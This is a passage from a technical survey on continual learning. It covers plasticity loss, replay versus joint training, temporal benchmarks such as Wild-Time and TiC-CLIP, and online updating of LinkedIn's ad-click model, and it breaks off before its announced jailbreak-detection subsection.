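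The best remedy also depends on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) tested warm starts from models trained on half the data and found that weight penalties worked well in most small networks but not in VGG-16. Shrink and perturb and resetting the last layer both worked well in VGG-16 but improved the smaller networks only marginally.

### Sudden and gradual change

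Most experiments on loss of plasticity switch abruptly between unrelated tasks, which may exaggerate the problem for streams that drift slowly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, repeatedly assigned new random labels to MNIST images. With abrupt changes, a four-layer network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When they divided each change into 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect through most of the run.

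They explain the difference in terms of the loss landscape, which gives the loss for every setting of the weights. Training moves the weights to a low point. A small change in the task moves that low point slightly, and gradient descent can follow it. After a large change, the weights may be in a poor region of the new landscape. Their proof assumes that each step only slightly rescales or rotates the landscape, and real drift may not meet this assumption.

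The way they blended the labels may also have helped. Halfway through each change, the target for every image was an equal probability for every class, which trains the network to be less confident, much as shrinking does. But the blending can't be the whole explanation, because replacing old examples with new ones a few at a time also helped in a text task.

A network can get worse even when the data change gradually. Dohare and colleagues trained very small networks on inputs whose slowly changing bits flipped one at a time. The correct answer for each input stayed fixed, so this was a slow covariate shift. The error still rose over 3 million examples with all six types of unit they tried, in some cases to the level of a linear model. The networks had only five hidden units and couldn't represent the correct rule exactly, so they had to keep adjusting their approximation. Larger networks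 might have done better.

### Larger and pretrained models

Warm starts are standard practice for large models. Developers take a pretrained model and continue training it on a smaller, more specific dataset, which usually gives better results than starting from scratch. This is compatible with the warm-start gap because the new dataset is usually too small to train a good model by itself.

Ash and Adams trained a ResNet-18 on one image dataset and then on varying fractions of another. A warm start often helped when the new data were scarce, but a fresh start frequently did better when there was enough new data. If the datasets were very different, a fresh start was sometimes better however much new data there was. Ash and Adams couldn't predict in advance how much new data it would take for a fresh start to do better. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two starts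 in each case.

Han and colleagues ran a comparable test on a language model with about 100 million parameters. They trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on a mixture of those articles and a larger set of web pages. Resetting all the weights before the second stage gave worse results than continuing, though the gap shrank as the first stage got longer. FIRE did better than either approach. Keeping what a model has learned can therefore help more than resetting it, even if the model has lost some plasticity.

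*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) per language, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of a ninth language, Vietnamese. The measure of plasticity was how quickly the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text fell.

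At first, more training on other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model started to learn it more slowly, and larger models generally reached this point later. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion, after about 9 trillion. They note that this agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but found no consistent effect in seven-billion-parameter models trained for 2 trillion. Both predictions extend the formula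 well beyond the sizes it was fitted to.

Three of the smaller models also learned Vietnamese more slowly after long training on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the effect doesn't require sudden changes or drift. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial learning speed after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

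The internal measurements were again inconsistent. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got slower. The 12-million-parameter model had one of the most severe declines, but its share of inactive units didn't rise after the fifth cycle. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) proposes repairing pretrained weights that are close to zero before fine-tuning, whereas most other remedies try to keep weights small.

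The changes in the language experiment were small. The 314-million-parameter model's average loss while learning Vietnamese improved by just over 1.5% before it began to worsen. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model with its own results after the first cycle rather than with a fresh model, so a decline on their measure doesn't mean that starting again would be better. For a developer with a large pretrained model and a modest amount of new data, continuing is usually the better choice. Retraining from scratch becomes more attractive when the new data greatly outnumber the old, or when the first round used poor labels.

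## Experiments comparing one pass through a stream with training on everything

In most warm-start experiments, the learner could keep all its old data. Continual learning researchers usually restrict access to old data and measure how much accuracy the learner loses compared with joint training, which is offline training on all the data mixed together.

### The standard benchmark

Researchers usually build the stream from an existing image dataset, as in the Split CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier. In Split-MNIST, a simple example that Son and colleagues describe, the learner trains on one pair of handwritten digits after another and is then tested on all ten.

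Split-MNIST is usually "class-incremental", meaning each task brings new classes and the model has to choose among all the classes seen so far. In a "domain-incremental" benchmark, the classes stay the same but the inputs change, for example from photographs to drawings. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a software library that reimplements 19 continual learning methods, focuses on the class-incremental kind, which most researchers consider harder. The model must learn to tell a 1 from a 7, for example, without training on both in the same task.

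These benchmarks mainly test memory. The final test gives every task equal weight, so a model that classifies the last two digits perfectly but has forgotten the rest scores about 20%. The labels never change, and old classes don't have to reappear in the stream. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, point out that the training data from all the tasks so far have the same distribution as the test data. Joint training therefore has a built-in advantage, and nearly matching it doesn't show that a learner would do well on next year's images.

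Son and colleagues warn that the usual forgetting score, which measures how much accuracy on a task drops after the model has learned it, can mislead too. A model that never learned the task has nothing to forget, so it gets a perfect score.

### The gap to offline training

*Cold Start Streaming Learning for Deep Networks* (Wolfe and Kyrillidis, 2022) compared several one-pass methods with offline training. One was REMIND, a method from 2020 that trains a network offline on the first part of the data, then freezes most of the network and trains the rest on the stream. The paper tested a version of REMIND with extra trainable layers on CIFAR-100. Even with unlimited storage for replay, the ratio of its accuracy to that of an offline model trained on the same classes averaged 0.79 over several tests. If the offline model got 70% right, a ratio of 0.79 would mean about 55% for the one-pass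 method.

Wolfe and Kyrillidis also report plain accuracies on four image datasets, which each network learned one after another. All the networks in this table started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The last column shows results for their own method, which updates the whole network and combines replay with heavy augmentation.

| Dataset | Offline | REMIND | Cold Start Streaming Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
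| Indoor scenes | 71.4% | 54.2% | 54.3% |
| Birds | 73.7% | 46.3% | 59.9% |
| Flowers | 92.0% | 78.1% | 88.4% |
| Aircraft | 76.1% | 36.6% | 45.3% |

REMIND was 14 to 39 points behind offline training, and the newer method was 4 to 31 points behind. On CORe50, the newer method had a ratio of up to 1.15, which would mean streaming beat offline training. But the offline models there used only simple flips and crops for augmentation, and Wolfe and Kyrillidis think this difference probably explains the result.

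In more recent experiments, accuracy has depended mostly on pretraining. Li and colleagues gave each method one pass through the stream in batches of ten images. On CIFAR-100, networks trained from scratch reached 5% to 25% accuracy, while all but one of the methods with pretrained networks reached 72% to 88%. On ImageNet-R, a harder dataset, every network trained from scratch stayed below 8%, and the best pretrained one reached 87%.

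Pretrained methods also seem to lose little accuracy when restricted to one pass. RanPAC, which keeps the pretrained network frozen and fits a classifier to its features, got 88.1% on CIFAR-100 in the one-pass test and 91.8% with its original training settings. WA, a replay method that trains from scratch, got 9.5% in the one-pass test and 51.6% with its original settings. These comparisons are rough because other settings may also have differed.

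These results show that a network with good general features can learn new classes quickly, but not that one pass can replace offline training, because pretraining is itself offline training on a large dataset. Performance can still depend heavily on how the benchmark groups classes into tasks. Li and colleagues built a stream from five datasets, including digits, clothing and photographs. When each task contained one dataset, RanPAC's final accuracy was 87%. When they mixed classes from all five datasets at random within each task, it fell to 58%, whereas the accuracy of ER-ACE, a replay method, fell only from 86% to 83%.

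### How replay works

Replay approximates joint training by keeping old examples in circulation. Wolfe and Kyrillidis's version repeats these steps for every new example:

1. Draw a few old examples at random from a store, called the buffer.
2. Combine them with the new example and augment all the images.
3. Make one gradient update on the combined batch.
4. Compress the new example and add it to the buffer.
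5. If the buffer is full, delete a random example from the class that has the most.

In step 3, the old examples counteract changes that would raise their loss. The target correction described earlier has a similar effect because it changes the labels of new examples.

A learner with replay goes through the stream once but can train on an example many times. Suppose it stores every example and adds 9 old ones, drawn uniformly at random, to each new one. When the buffer holds t examples, each has a 9/t chance of being drawn per update, so over a stream of n examples, example i is replayed about 9 · ln(n/i) times. With n = 100,000, that is about 41 times for example 1,000 but only once for example 90,000. The learner therefore trains much more on old data than on recent data.

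The same imbalance appears in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where a language model learned five subjects in turn with a fixed amount of replay per stage. Logic received 16 replay steps in total, while safety, a later subject, received only one. The average score rose by about two points when each earlier subject received a fixed share instead.

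Replay also doesn't prevent all forgetting. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reduced forgetting by a further 6 to 9 points on four split image datasets by also storing a reference copy of the network's internal representation of each old example.

### Comparisons with equal storage

Published comparisons often don't account for how much each method stores. A buffer of 20,000 ImageNet images takes about 3 GB, according to *No Forgetting Learning* (2025), while some competing methods store no images.

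Li and colleagues compared methods by the total extra memory they used, including stored images, features and copies of old models. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of iCaRL, an early replay method, rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91% with 100 MB. But 100 MB can hold about 32,000 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, nearly two-thirds of the training set, so the 91% result is weak evidence about learning with limited memory.

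Compressing stored images can improve accuracy by fitting more of them into the same space. *Memory Replay with Data Compression for Continual Learning* (2022) limited storage to the equivalent of 1,000 original images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In a stream with 25 stages, storing more images at lower quality raised one method's average accuracy from 62.1% to 68.2%. Too much compression can remove details the network needs, and *FETCH* (2024) found that accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate level of compression.

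### Comparisons with equal computation

Many continual learning methods add computation to replay. Distillation, for example, runs an earlier copy of the network on each batch and trains the current network to stay close to the copy's outputs. If computation is limited, this leaves fewer training updates.

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) compared methods that could store all past data but had the same amount of computation. The network had already learned 1,000 ImageNet classes and then received 1.2 million images of 1,000 other classes in 20 stages. Plain replay made 400 updates per stage on 1,500 images each, so each stage's updates covered between a quarter and half of the stored data. Distillation methods made 267 updates per stage, and methods that used computation to choose which examples to replay made 200.

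None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat plain replay. When new classes arrived in groups, replay averaged 64.9% and the best distillation methods about 64%. On the stream of landmark photographs from the first section, the figures were 35.7% and 26.4%. Distillation did better with more computation, but on the landmarks it still finished 11.4 points behind replay with 40 updates per stage and 3.9 points behind with 400.

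Training offline on all the data so far was more accurate than any of the continual methods, but it was also allowed more computation. After stage t, the offline model could use t times the compute budget for one stage. Retraining after each of the 20 stages would therefore take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 stage budgets, about ten times the 20 needed for replay.

Many benchmarks let a learner store only 20 images per class, about 4% of the training data. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested larger buffers on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. The larger buffers reduced forgetting, and simple replay outperformed more complicated methods with less computation, but the network became worse at learning new classes. By the tenth task, a learner that has stored everything has nine old images for every new one, so the new classes have less influence on each update. Resetting the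 weights before each task restored the network's ability to fit the data, consistent with the warm-start experiments, but resetting all of them requires a full retraining.

### A classifier that ignores its input

Replay improves accuracy on past data, but it can look harmful on the usual test of adaptation, which is accuracy on the next example. Hammoud and colleagues argue that this test is flawed. Their "blind" classifier, which only repeats recent labels, also beats random guessing on a stream of 39 million photographs labeled by place. Predicting the most common of the last ten labels gives 17% accuracy, compared with 2% for random guessing.

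Neural networks can also exploit these runs of repeated labels. The landmark classifier that scored 82% on the next example and 5% on past data was a pretrained network with only its last layer trained, using just the latest images. It beat the best existing method tested on the landmarks by more than 30 points. A network with all its layers trained on a uniform sample of past images scored only 34% on the next example but 42% on past data.

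Hammoud and colleagues propose measuring "near-future accuracy" instead. After training on example t, the model predicts example t + 1 + S, where the shift S is just large enough to reduce the blind classifier to chance level. The shift was 256 examples for the landmarks and 16,384 for the stream of places. Keeping it small limits how much the distribution can change between training and testing.

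The new test reversed the ranking. On the landmarks, the networks trained only on recent images lost about 70 points, while uniform replay scored about the same as before and well above them. Among a wider set of methods, the best with ten updates per batch reached 38% on near-future landmarks and 77% on past ones. With only one update per batch, the best was a nearest-neighbor classifier on fixed pretrained features, which scored 29%. This classifier stores examples and compares new images with them, without training a network.

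Near-future accuracy amounts to next-example accuracy with labels that arrive S examples late. It is the better test for systems with delayed labels and for finding out whether a model has learned anything about the images. If labels arrive immediately, though, a run of identical labels is a useful clue to the next label, and a deployed classifier may as well use it. A simple rule about recent labels could do this without sacrificing what the network learned earlier.

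Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retaining old information helps a model adapt. That makes sense for landmarks, because an old photograph of the Eiffel Tower still has the correct label. Their experiments don't test whether the conclusion holds when old labels become wrong.

### Training on recent video frames

Wang and colleagues found a case where updating on recent data beat training on everything, even though no labels changed. Their task was segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They started with a network trained on labeled still images and applied it to videos, where it received no labels.

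The network learned from the video through a second task that needs no labels. It has a shared encoder with two outputs, one for segmentation and one for reconstructing images. For each new frame, the online version worked as follows:

1. Take a batch of frames from the latest 16, including the current one, and hide 80% of each image.
2. Make one gradient update to improve the reconstruction of the hidden parts.
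3. Segment the current frame with the updated encoder.
4. Keep the new weights as the starting point for the next frame.

At ten frames per second, the window covers 1.6 seconds. The offline version trained on all frames of the same video, including future ones, in random order before making any predictions. Wang and colleagues also gave it an unrealistic advantage by stopping its training when it did best on the test.

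The table shows scores out of 100 on three five-minute videos filmed by people walking around, and on a set of shorter driving videos. The first column measures how well the model outlines individual objects, and the second also covers background areas.

| Model | Walking, objects | Walking, whole scene | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 16.7 | 13.9 | 52.5 |
| Trained on all frames | 33.6 | 19.6 | 51.2 |
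| Trained on the current frame, then reset | 35.4 | 20.1 | 52.5 |
| Online, last 16 frames | 37.6 | 21.7 | 54.3 |

The online model beat the offline one on all three measures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "locality", meaning that the frames just before the current one show nearly the same scene, while much earlier frames may show a different place. In their example, the camera is inside a lecture hall. A frame from one second ago helps, but one from 20 seconds ago was filmed before the person entered. Their analysis of window length gives the same kind of trade-off as the theory of gradual drift, and in the experiments very short and very long windows did worse than those in between.

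The researchers tested the explanation by shuffling the frames within each driving video. This can't change the offline model's score, because offline training already shuffles the frames, but the online model became worse than the frozen one.

On the walking videos, however, most of the gain came from adapting to each frame separately. Adapting to the current frame and then resetting the weights raised the object score by 18.7 points, while carrying information forward from earlier frames added only 2.2. On the driving videos, adapting to single frames gave no improvement, so the whole gain came from carrying information forward. The walking results come from only three videos. Neither the online nor the offline model had labels for the video, so the experiment doesn't show that online updating would beat supervised training on all the frames.

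*Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (Modi, Noel and colleagues, 2026) increased the lead with a method that updates the network only when a frame differs enough from the network's prediction. When a frame leaves the window, the method also trains the network to undo its adaptation to that frame. The method scored 45.1 for objects and 29.6 for whole scenes on the walking videos, and took 0.7 seconds per frame instead of 4.1.

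### When less data helps

More data can make a classifier worse if the right answer depends on a condition that the model can't observe or can't use properly. Suppose a classifier sees only an object's brightness, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 when the brightness is above 0.3 indoors or above 0.7 outdoors, and 0 otherwise. If half the examples come from each place, a single threshold trained on all of them gets at least 20% wrong. A learner that trains on recent examples can move its threshold after each change of place and then make almost no mistakes until the next change.

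If the classifier also receives a reliable signal for "indoors" or "outdoors", it can learn both thresholds from the full dataset without needing to forget either. Without that signal, recent data are useful because they indirectly reveal the current place. A large network can often recognize the place from the image, but it may still not learn to handle every place equally well. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why preparing for all possible scenes is harder than adapting to one.

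The condition must also last long enough for the learner to benefit. If indoor and outdoor examples alternated at random, the latest examples would give the learner no information about the next one, as with the shuffled video frames. In earlier experiments on adapting to video, artificial noise or weather affected all the frames in the same way. Training on as many frames as possible worked best in those experiments because every frame helped the network learn to ignore the same disturbance.

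Finally, the learner needs enough recent data to adapt, and the test has to use current examples. A video model starts with features learned from a large offline dataset, and each new frame gives it thousands of pixels to reconstruct, so 16 frames can be enough. A network that starts from random weights and gets one label per image has far less information to learn from. If the test also includes earlier scenes, weights adapted to the current scene may do poorly on them, unless the model can adapt again before each prediction.

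## Benchmarks built from data with real dates

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose how the data would change, for example by splitting a dataset into tasks or assigning new labels. Records with real dates contain changes that actually happened. Researchers can also use them to test a frozen model on the records that came next.

### Six tasks with a cut-off date

Yao and colleagues built their 2022 benchmark, *Wild-Time*, around this test. It has six tasks from five datasets. Two are to identify a student's gender from a yearbook portrait and to identify which of 62 kinds of land use a satellite image shows. Another two use hospital patients' diagnosis and treatment codes, one to predict whether a patient will die in hospital and the other to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 15 days. The last two are to sort news headlines into 11 sections and to sort research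 papers into 172 subjects by title alone.

The standard model trains offline on all the earlier data mixed together. Yao and colleagues held back some examples from the training years, so the table shows the model's scores on unseen examples from both those years and later years.

| Task | Training years | Test years | Score, training years | Score, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 97.99% | 79.50% |
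| Satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.07% | 54.07% |
| Hospital readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.00% | 61.33% |
| Hospital mortality (AUC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.89% | 72.89% |
| News headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.40% | 70.42% |
| Research papers | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.78% | 45.94% |

Five of the scores are accuracies. The mortality score is an AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Accuracy would be a poor measure for mortality because most patients survive, so a model that always predicted survival would score well.

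The drops average 11.5 points, but a dataset picked at random would probably show a smaller drop, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which performance fell substantially over time. For each dataset, they then tried a range of cut-off dates and kept the one with the largest drop. They left out a rainfall dataset because a model trained only on the earlier months did almost as well on the later ones (46.1%) as a model trained on all months (47.6%).

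### Joint training against fine-tuning in date order

The same benchmark compares joint training with incremental fine-tuning, which takes the training years in order. At each step, the network starts from its previous weights and trains only on the newest data. Both models stop learning at the cut-off date, so the comparison tests whether training in date order prepares a model better for the future. It doesn't measure the benefit of updating a model after deployment.

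The next table gives scores on the later years, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Task | Joint training | Fine-tuning in order |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 54.1 ± 0.3 | 44.2 ± 0.6 |
| Hospital mortality (AUC) | 72.9 ± 9.0 | 63.4 ± 1.9 |
| News headlines | 70.4 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 0.1 |
| Research papers | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 50.3 ± 0.4 |
| Yearbook portraits | 79.5 ± 6.2 | 82.0 ± 1.5 |
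| Hospital readmission | 61.3 ± 3.5 | 62.2 ± 3.7 |

Joint training and fine-tuning each lead on three tasks, but only two of the leads are clear. Joint training is about 28 standard errors ahead on satellite images, and fine-tuning is about seven ahead on research papers. The 9.5-point gap on mortality is less than two standard errors because the joint model's score varied so much between runs. The other three gaps are well within the variation between runs.

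Yao and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's successes to its bias toward the last few periods, which helps when the data change gradually. If they are right, a fine-tuned model should do worse than a jointly trained one on the training years as a whole and better on later ones. The results on research papers fit this prediction. Fine-tuning's accuracy was 2.4 points lower than joint training's on the training years and 4.4 points higher afterwards, so it fell by 1.1 points across the cut-off, compared with 7.8 for joint training. Fine-tuning stayed ahead, by 48.9% to 46.1%, when both methods had only a third as much training data.

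On the satellite images, by contrast, the fine-tuned model was 10 points behind joint training on both the training years and the later years, so it was a worse classifier overall. Any bias toward recent images brought no visible benefit. Eight of the 12 alternatives to joint training, including fine-tuning, scored between 43.9% and 45.0% on the later images although they work in very different ways, so something in the training setup may have limited them all.

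On the mortality task, fine-tuning and joint training did about equally well on the training years, and fine-tuning did worse, if anything, on the later years. The yearbook result also depends on the amount of data. With a third of the data, fine-tuning did no better than guessing on the portraits, while joint training still got 77% of the later ones right. So the recency explanation has good support on one of the six tasks.

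### Outdated models and harder data

A frozen model can lose accuracy because it is out of date or because the later examples are harder for any model. To separate these causes, Yao and colleagues also trained a hindsight model on data from all years and tested it on the later years.

On five of the tasks it recovered most or all of the loss. Mortality AUC rose back to 91.0%, headline accuracy to 78.1% and portrait accuracy to 94.6%. The later examples were therefore learnable, and the frozen models lacked the right training data. The paper doesn't make clear whether the test examples were excluded from training, so these scores may be somewhat too high.

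On readmission, by contrast, the frozen model did better in the later years, getting 61.3% right compared with 57.2% for the hindsight model. More recent training data didn't help, so the 12-point drop on that task probably has little to do with the model's age. A hospital that retrained its model in response to such a drop might gain nothing.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn this distinction into a measurement. They compare an old model with reference models trained on each later period:

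adaptation score = (old model's average accuracy on the next n periods) / (reference models' average accuracy on those periods)

An adaptation score of 100% means that the old model does as well as the newer ones. One yearbook model for the period around 1970 had an accuracy of about 99% on portraits from its own time and 77% on later ones, yet its adaptation score was close to 90%. That implies an accuracy of about 86% for the newer models used as the reference. Of the 22 percentage points lost, roughly 13 would then be due to harder portraits and nine to an outdated model.

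This reading depends on the reference models being good. Iovine and colleagues' standard offline model trains on a single year's data, which for the yearbooks means a few hundred portraits. It can score low because its training set is small, which makes the old model look better adapted than it is. The *Wild-Time* hindsight model averaged 94.6% on later portraits, which suggests that most of them aren't especially hard. But it got only 78.6% in its worst year, so the portraits from some years probably are hard.

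The size of the training set may also explain why two studies of the satellite images got opposite results. Iovine and colleagues trained each offline model on one year of data and found that fine-tuning did slightly better on later years (27.1% against 25.7%). In *Wild-Time*, the offline model trained on all the earlier years together and beat fine-tuning by 10 points. A fine-tuned model carries over what it learned from previous years, which gives it an advantage over an offline model trained on only one year.

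The type of network also affects how much accuracy a model loses on data from after its training period. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, retrained 12 networks on all the yearbook portraits up to each of several cut-off years and tested each version on later years. They also tested nine pretrained image encoders, training only a new last layer. A convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns, averaged 92.8% accuracy on the last year of its training period and 79.0% on later years. A simple fully connected network fell from 69.3% to 62.3%, a drop about half as large. The pretrained encoders lost between 8 and 10 points.

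Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that best separate the classes in one period are often the first to go out of date. Maps of what influenced the predictions support this conclusion. With training data up to 1970, the convolutional network relied mainly on a small area around the eyes, while the simple network used the whole picture. However, a model with a small drop can still be the worse choice, since the simple network was 17 points less accurate on later years than the convolutional one. The networks also differed in size, and the smallest of each kind tended to lose less accuracy, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of design from that of size.

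On research papers, nearly all the models lost about 3 points. All of them relied on pretrained language models that could already recognize the topics.

### Fine-tuning on the latest period

A developer who has some labels from the current period can also train on all the history first and then fine-tune on the newest data. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) compared this approach with several alternatives in *Seq-to-Final*. They made five artificial sequences from CIFAR images, each with 16,000 older images and 4,000 from the final period. They also used the yearbook portraits as a real case, with 2000–2013 as the final period. All tests used unseen images from the final period. The table gives average accuracy over 12 network designs.

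| Changes, in order | Final period only | All periods mixed | History, then final period | Each period in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, swapped labels, rotation | 54% | 51% | 58% | 59% |
| Rotation, noise, swapped labels | 54% | 19% | 61% | 61% |
| Rotation that depends on the class, three times | 59% | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Red tint, three times | 55% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| New subtypes within classes, three times | 40% | 48% | 51% | 53% |
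| Yearbook portraits | 82% | 86% | 89% | 94% |

The second row shows concept shift. The labels change just before the final period, so four-fifths of the mixed training set is mislabeled, and accuracy falls to 19%. Discarding all the history gives 54%, but pretraining on it and then fine-tuning gives 61%, and retraining the last layer before the rest gives 64%. The features a network learned for telling cats from ships under the old labels still work, so it mainly has to learn which label now goes with which class. Old data with outdated labels can therefore still help, as long as the final stage of training uses only current labels.

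Training on the periods in order made almost no difference on the artificial sequences. On the portraits it was 5 points better than pretraining on mixed history, but retraining the last layer first reached 93%, which closed most of that gap too. Ji and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested gain little from the order of the history. Their experiments are less informative about gradual drift, since each artificial sequence changes in only three jumps.

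A developer can also favor recent data within a single round of offline training, by giving each past period a weight. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* models the changes between periods as random and shows that the best weights β_k minimize

(expected squared mismatch between the weighted past and the next period) + Σ β_k² · r_k

The sum runs over past periods, and r_k is larger for periods with fewer examples. The first term usually favors recent data and the second favors spreading the weight over many periods, so this is another form of the window trade-off from the theory of gradual drift.

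The method was tested by refitting the last layer of the *Wild-Time* yearbook models on weighted data from before the cut-off. Accuracy on the later portraits rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for the jointly trained model but only from 81.9% to 82.2% for the fine-tuned one, as we would expect if fine-tuning already favors recent portraits. Two incremental methods that protect old knowledge gained 4.5 and 5.6 points. But the comparison doesn't include refitting with equal weights, so part of these gains may come from the refitting itself.

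### Repeated updates and their cost

The experiments above mostly test one decision at one date. In *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*, Peleška and Šír (2026) simulated growing databases with records from a question-and-answer website, Formula 1 races, clinical trials and online advertisements. Whenever a new block of data arrived, they either retrained a network from scratch on all the data or continued training from the previous weights. For continued training, they used all the data, only the new block, or an equal mixture of new and old data.

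The claim in the paper's abstract that continued models "consistently outperform" retrained ones is too strong. Among the seven classification tasks, training on only the new block gave a clearly higher AUC than retraining for predicting which website users would earn a badge (89.0% against 88.2%) and which drivers would take a top-three place (89.8% against 86.7%). For predicting the outcome of clinical trials, retraining was slightly better (65.7% against 65.3%) and well ahead of continuing on all the data (63.3%). All four methods were level on a task about visits to the advertising site.

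The limit on updates also put the retrained models at a disadvantage. Every model could make at most 2,000 updates per round, on 128 examples each, or 256,000 examples in total. The badge task had 3.4 million training examples, so a retrained network could use less than 8% of them, while a continued network also kept what it had learned in earlier rounds. The results are good evidence that continuing is better when training in each round is limited, but they don't show how it compares with retraining a network until it stops improving.

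Computation is the main reason to avoid retraining the largest models. *TiC-CLIP* cites one large image-and-text model that took 240,000 GPU hours to train, or about a month on 400 GPUs. Such models, called CLIP models, learn to match pictures with their captions. They can then classify a picture by choosing the description that fits best, without training on labeled examples of the classes.

The largest *TiC-CLIP* dataset has 12.7 billion captioned images from 2014 to 2022, dated by when a web crawler first found them. Each year the learner receives the new images and a fixed amount of computation. It is compared with a model retrained from scratch each year, using more computation as the data accumulate. Continuing from the previous weights while replaying all the old data performed about as well as retraining and used 2.5 to 2.7 times less computation. So either warm starts did less harm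 here than in smaller networks, or the replay made up for it. This method doesn't save storage, because it has to keep all the old images.

Updating these models does matter, although standard tests can hide it. *TiC-CLIP* compared OpenAI's original CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with models trained on data up to 2022. The older models looked slightly more robust on ImageNet and its variants, but they were about 8% less accurate at matching captions to images from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. Their loss in classification was smaller, averaging about 1% across ImageNet's categories, but it was about 4% for motor vehicles, whose appearance changes faster than that of most animals or plants.

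Averages can mislead for language models too. In *TiC-LM*, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, replay hurt performance on the fast-moving subjects, which most need updating.

### What the dates leave out

A date shows when an example appeared but not why a classifier gets it wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate covariate shift from concept shift, and the class frequencies also changed in all their tasks. The research papers in their data probably contain all three kinds of change. New topics appear, and some subjects grow faster than others. Titles about attacks on neural networks used to belong mostly to computer security but have increasingly moved to machine learning, so the right label for similar titles has changed.

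What to do with old data depends on why the data changed. In the artificial sequences of Ji and colleagues, training on all periods together was 10 points better than training on only the final one after a change of tint, but 35 points worse after a late swap of labels. Real data rarely come with a record of what caused the change. To find out how many old labels are wrong, someone would have to relabel a sample of old examples by current standards.

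AUC compares one patient who died with one who survived, so a change in the death rate alone would leave a frozen model's AUC the same, apart from sampling noise. The 18-point fall on hospital mortality must therefore involve a change in the records of patients within each group, though it could still be covariate shift, concept shift or both.

Pretraining also makes the cut-off date less strict. When Holzinger and Colletti test an encoder pretrained on modern images, using a yearbook cut-off of 1950, only its last layer is limited to old portraits. The encoder may already have learned from pictures of later hairstyles and clothes, which could partly explain why its performance declines more slowly. Data selection can introduce the opposite bias. *TiC-CLIP* reports preliminary evidence that filtering web images with an existing CLIP model favors images from earlier years.

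Repeated training runs can't show how a method would perform if the data had changed differently. The three runs per method in *Wild-Time* vary the random seed, but they all cover the same changes in fashion between 1970 and 2013. Five of the studies in this section use the same collection of yearbook portraits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across five separate datasets would be.

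## Classifiers in use: advertising, malware and jailbreak detection

Benchmarks usually supply each label as soon as a method needs it and don't count the time retraining takes. A company that runs a classifier has to wait for labels, prepare the data and train a new model while the data keep changing, so even a new model is slightly out of date when it is deployed. In advertising, a delay of a few hours can matter because a new campaign can reach thousands of viewers within minutes.

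### Online updates between full retrainings

LinkedIn, the professional network, uses a classifier to estimate how likely a member is to click an ad. Ramanath, Salomatin and colleagues (2021), in *Lambda Learner*, describe how the company combined offline and online training. Their model adds up several scores:

score = general model + corrections for the ad, the campaign and the advertiser

The large general model is trained offline on two to four weeks of data. It is robust to small shifts in the data, so LinkedIn can leave it unchanged for days. The corrections to it are small linear models that go out of date much faster. Offline retraining could refresh them only every 8 to 24 hours, while Lambda Learner updates them online within minutes of new clicks.

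For each batch of new examples, it finds the coefficients β that minimize

loss on the new batch + (δ/2) · (β − β_old)ᵀ H (β − β_old) + (λ/2) · ‖β‖²

The middle term replaces the old data, which the online update doesn't revisit. H measures how steeply the loss on the old data rises when the coefficients move away from their old values. The factor δ is slightly below 1, so old examples gradually count for less. The last term keeps the coefficients small.

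Suppose an ad's coefficient is 0 and the new batch alone would put it at 1, with a steepness of 5. Suppose also that δ = 0.95 and there is no last term. If the ad has a long history and H is 100, the coefficient moves to 5/(95 + 5) = 0.05. If the ad is new and H is only 5, it moves to 5/(4.75 + 5) = 0.51, about ten times as far.

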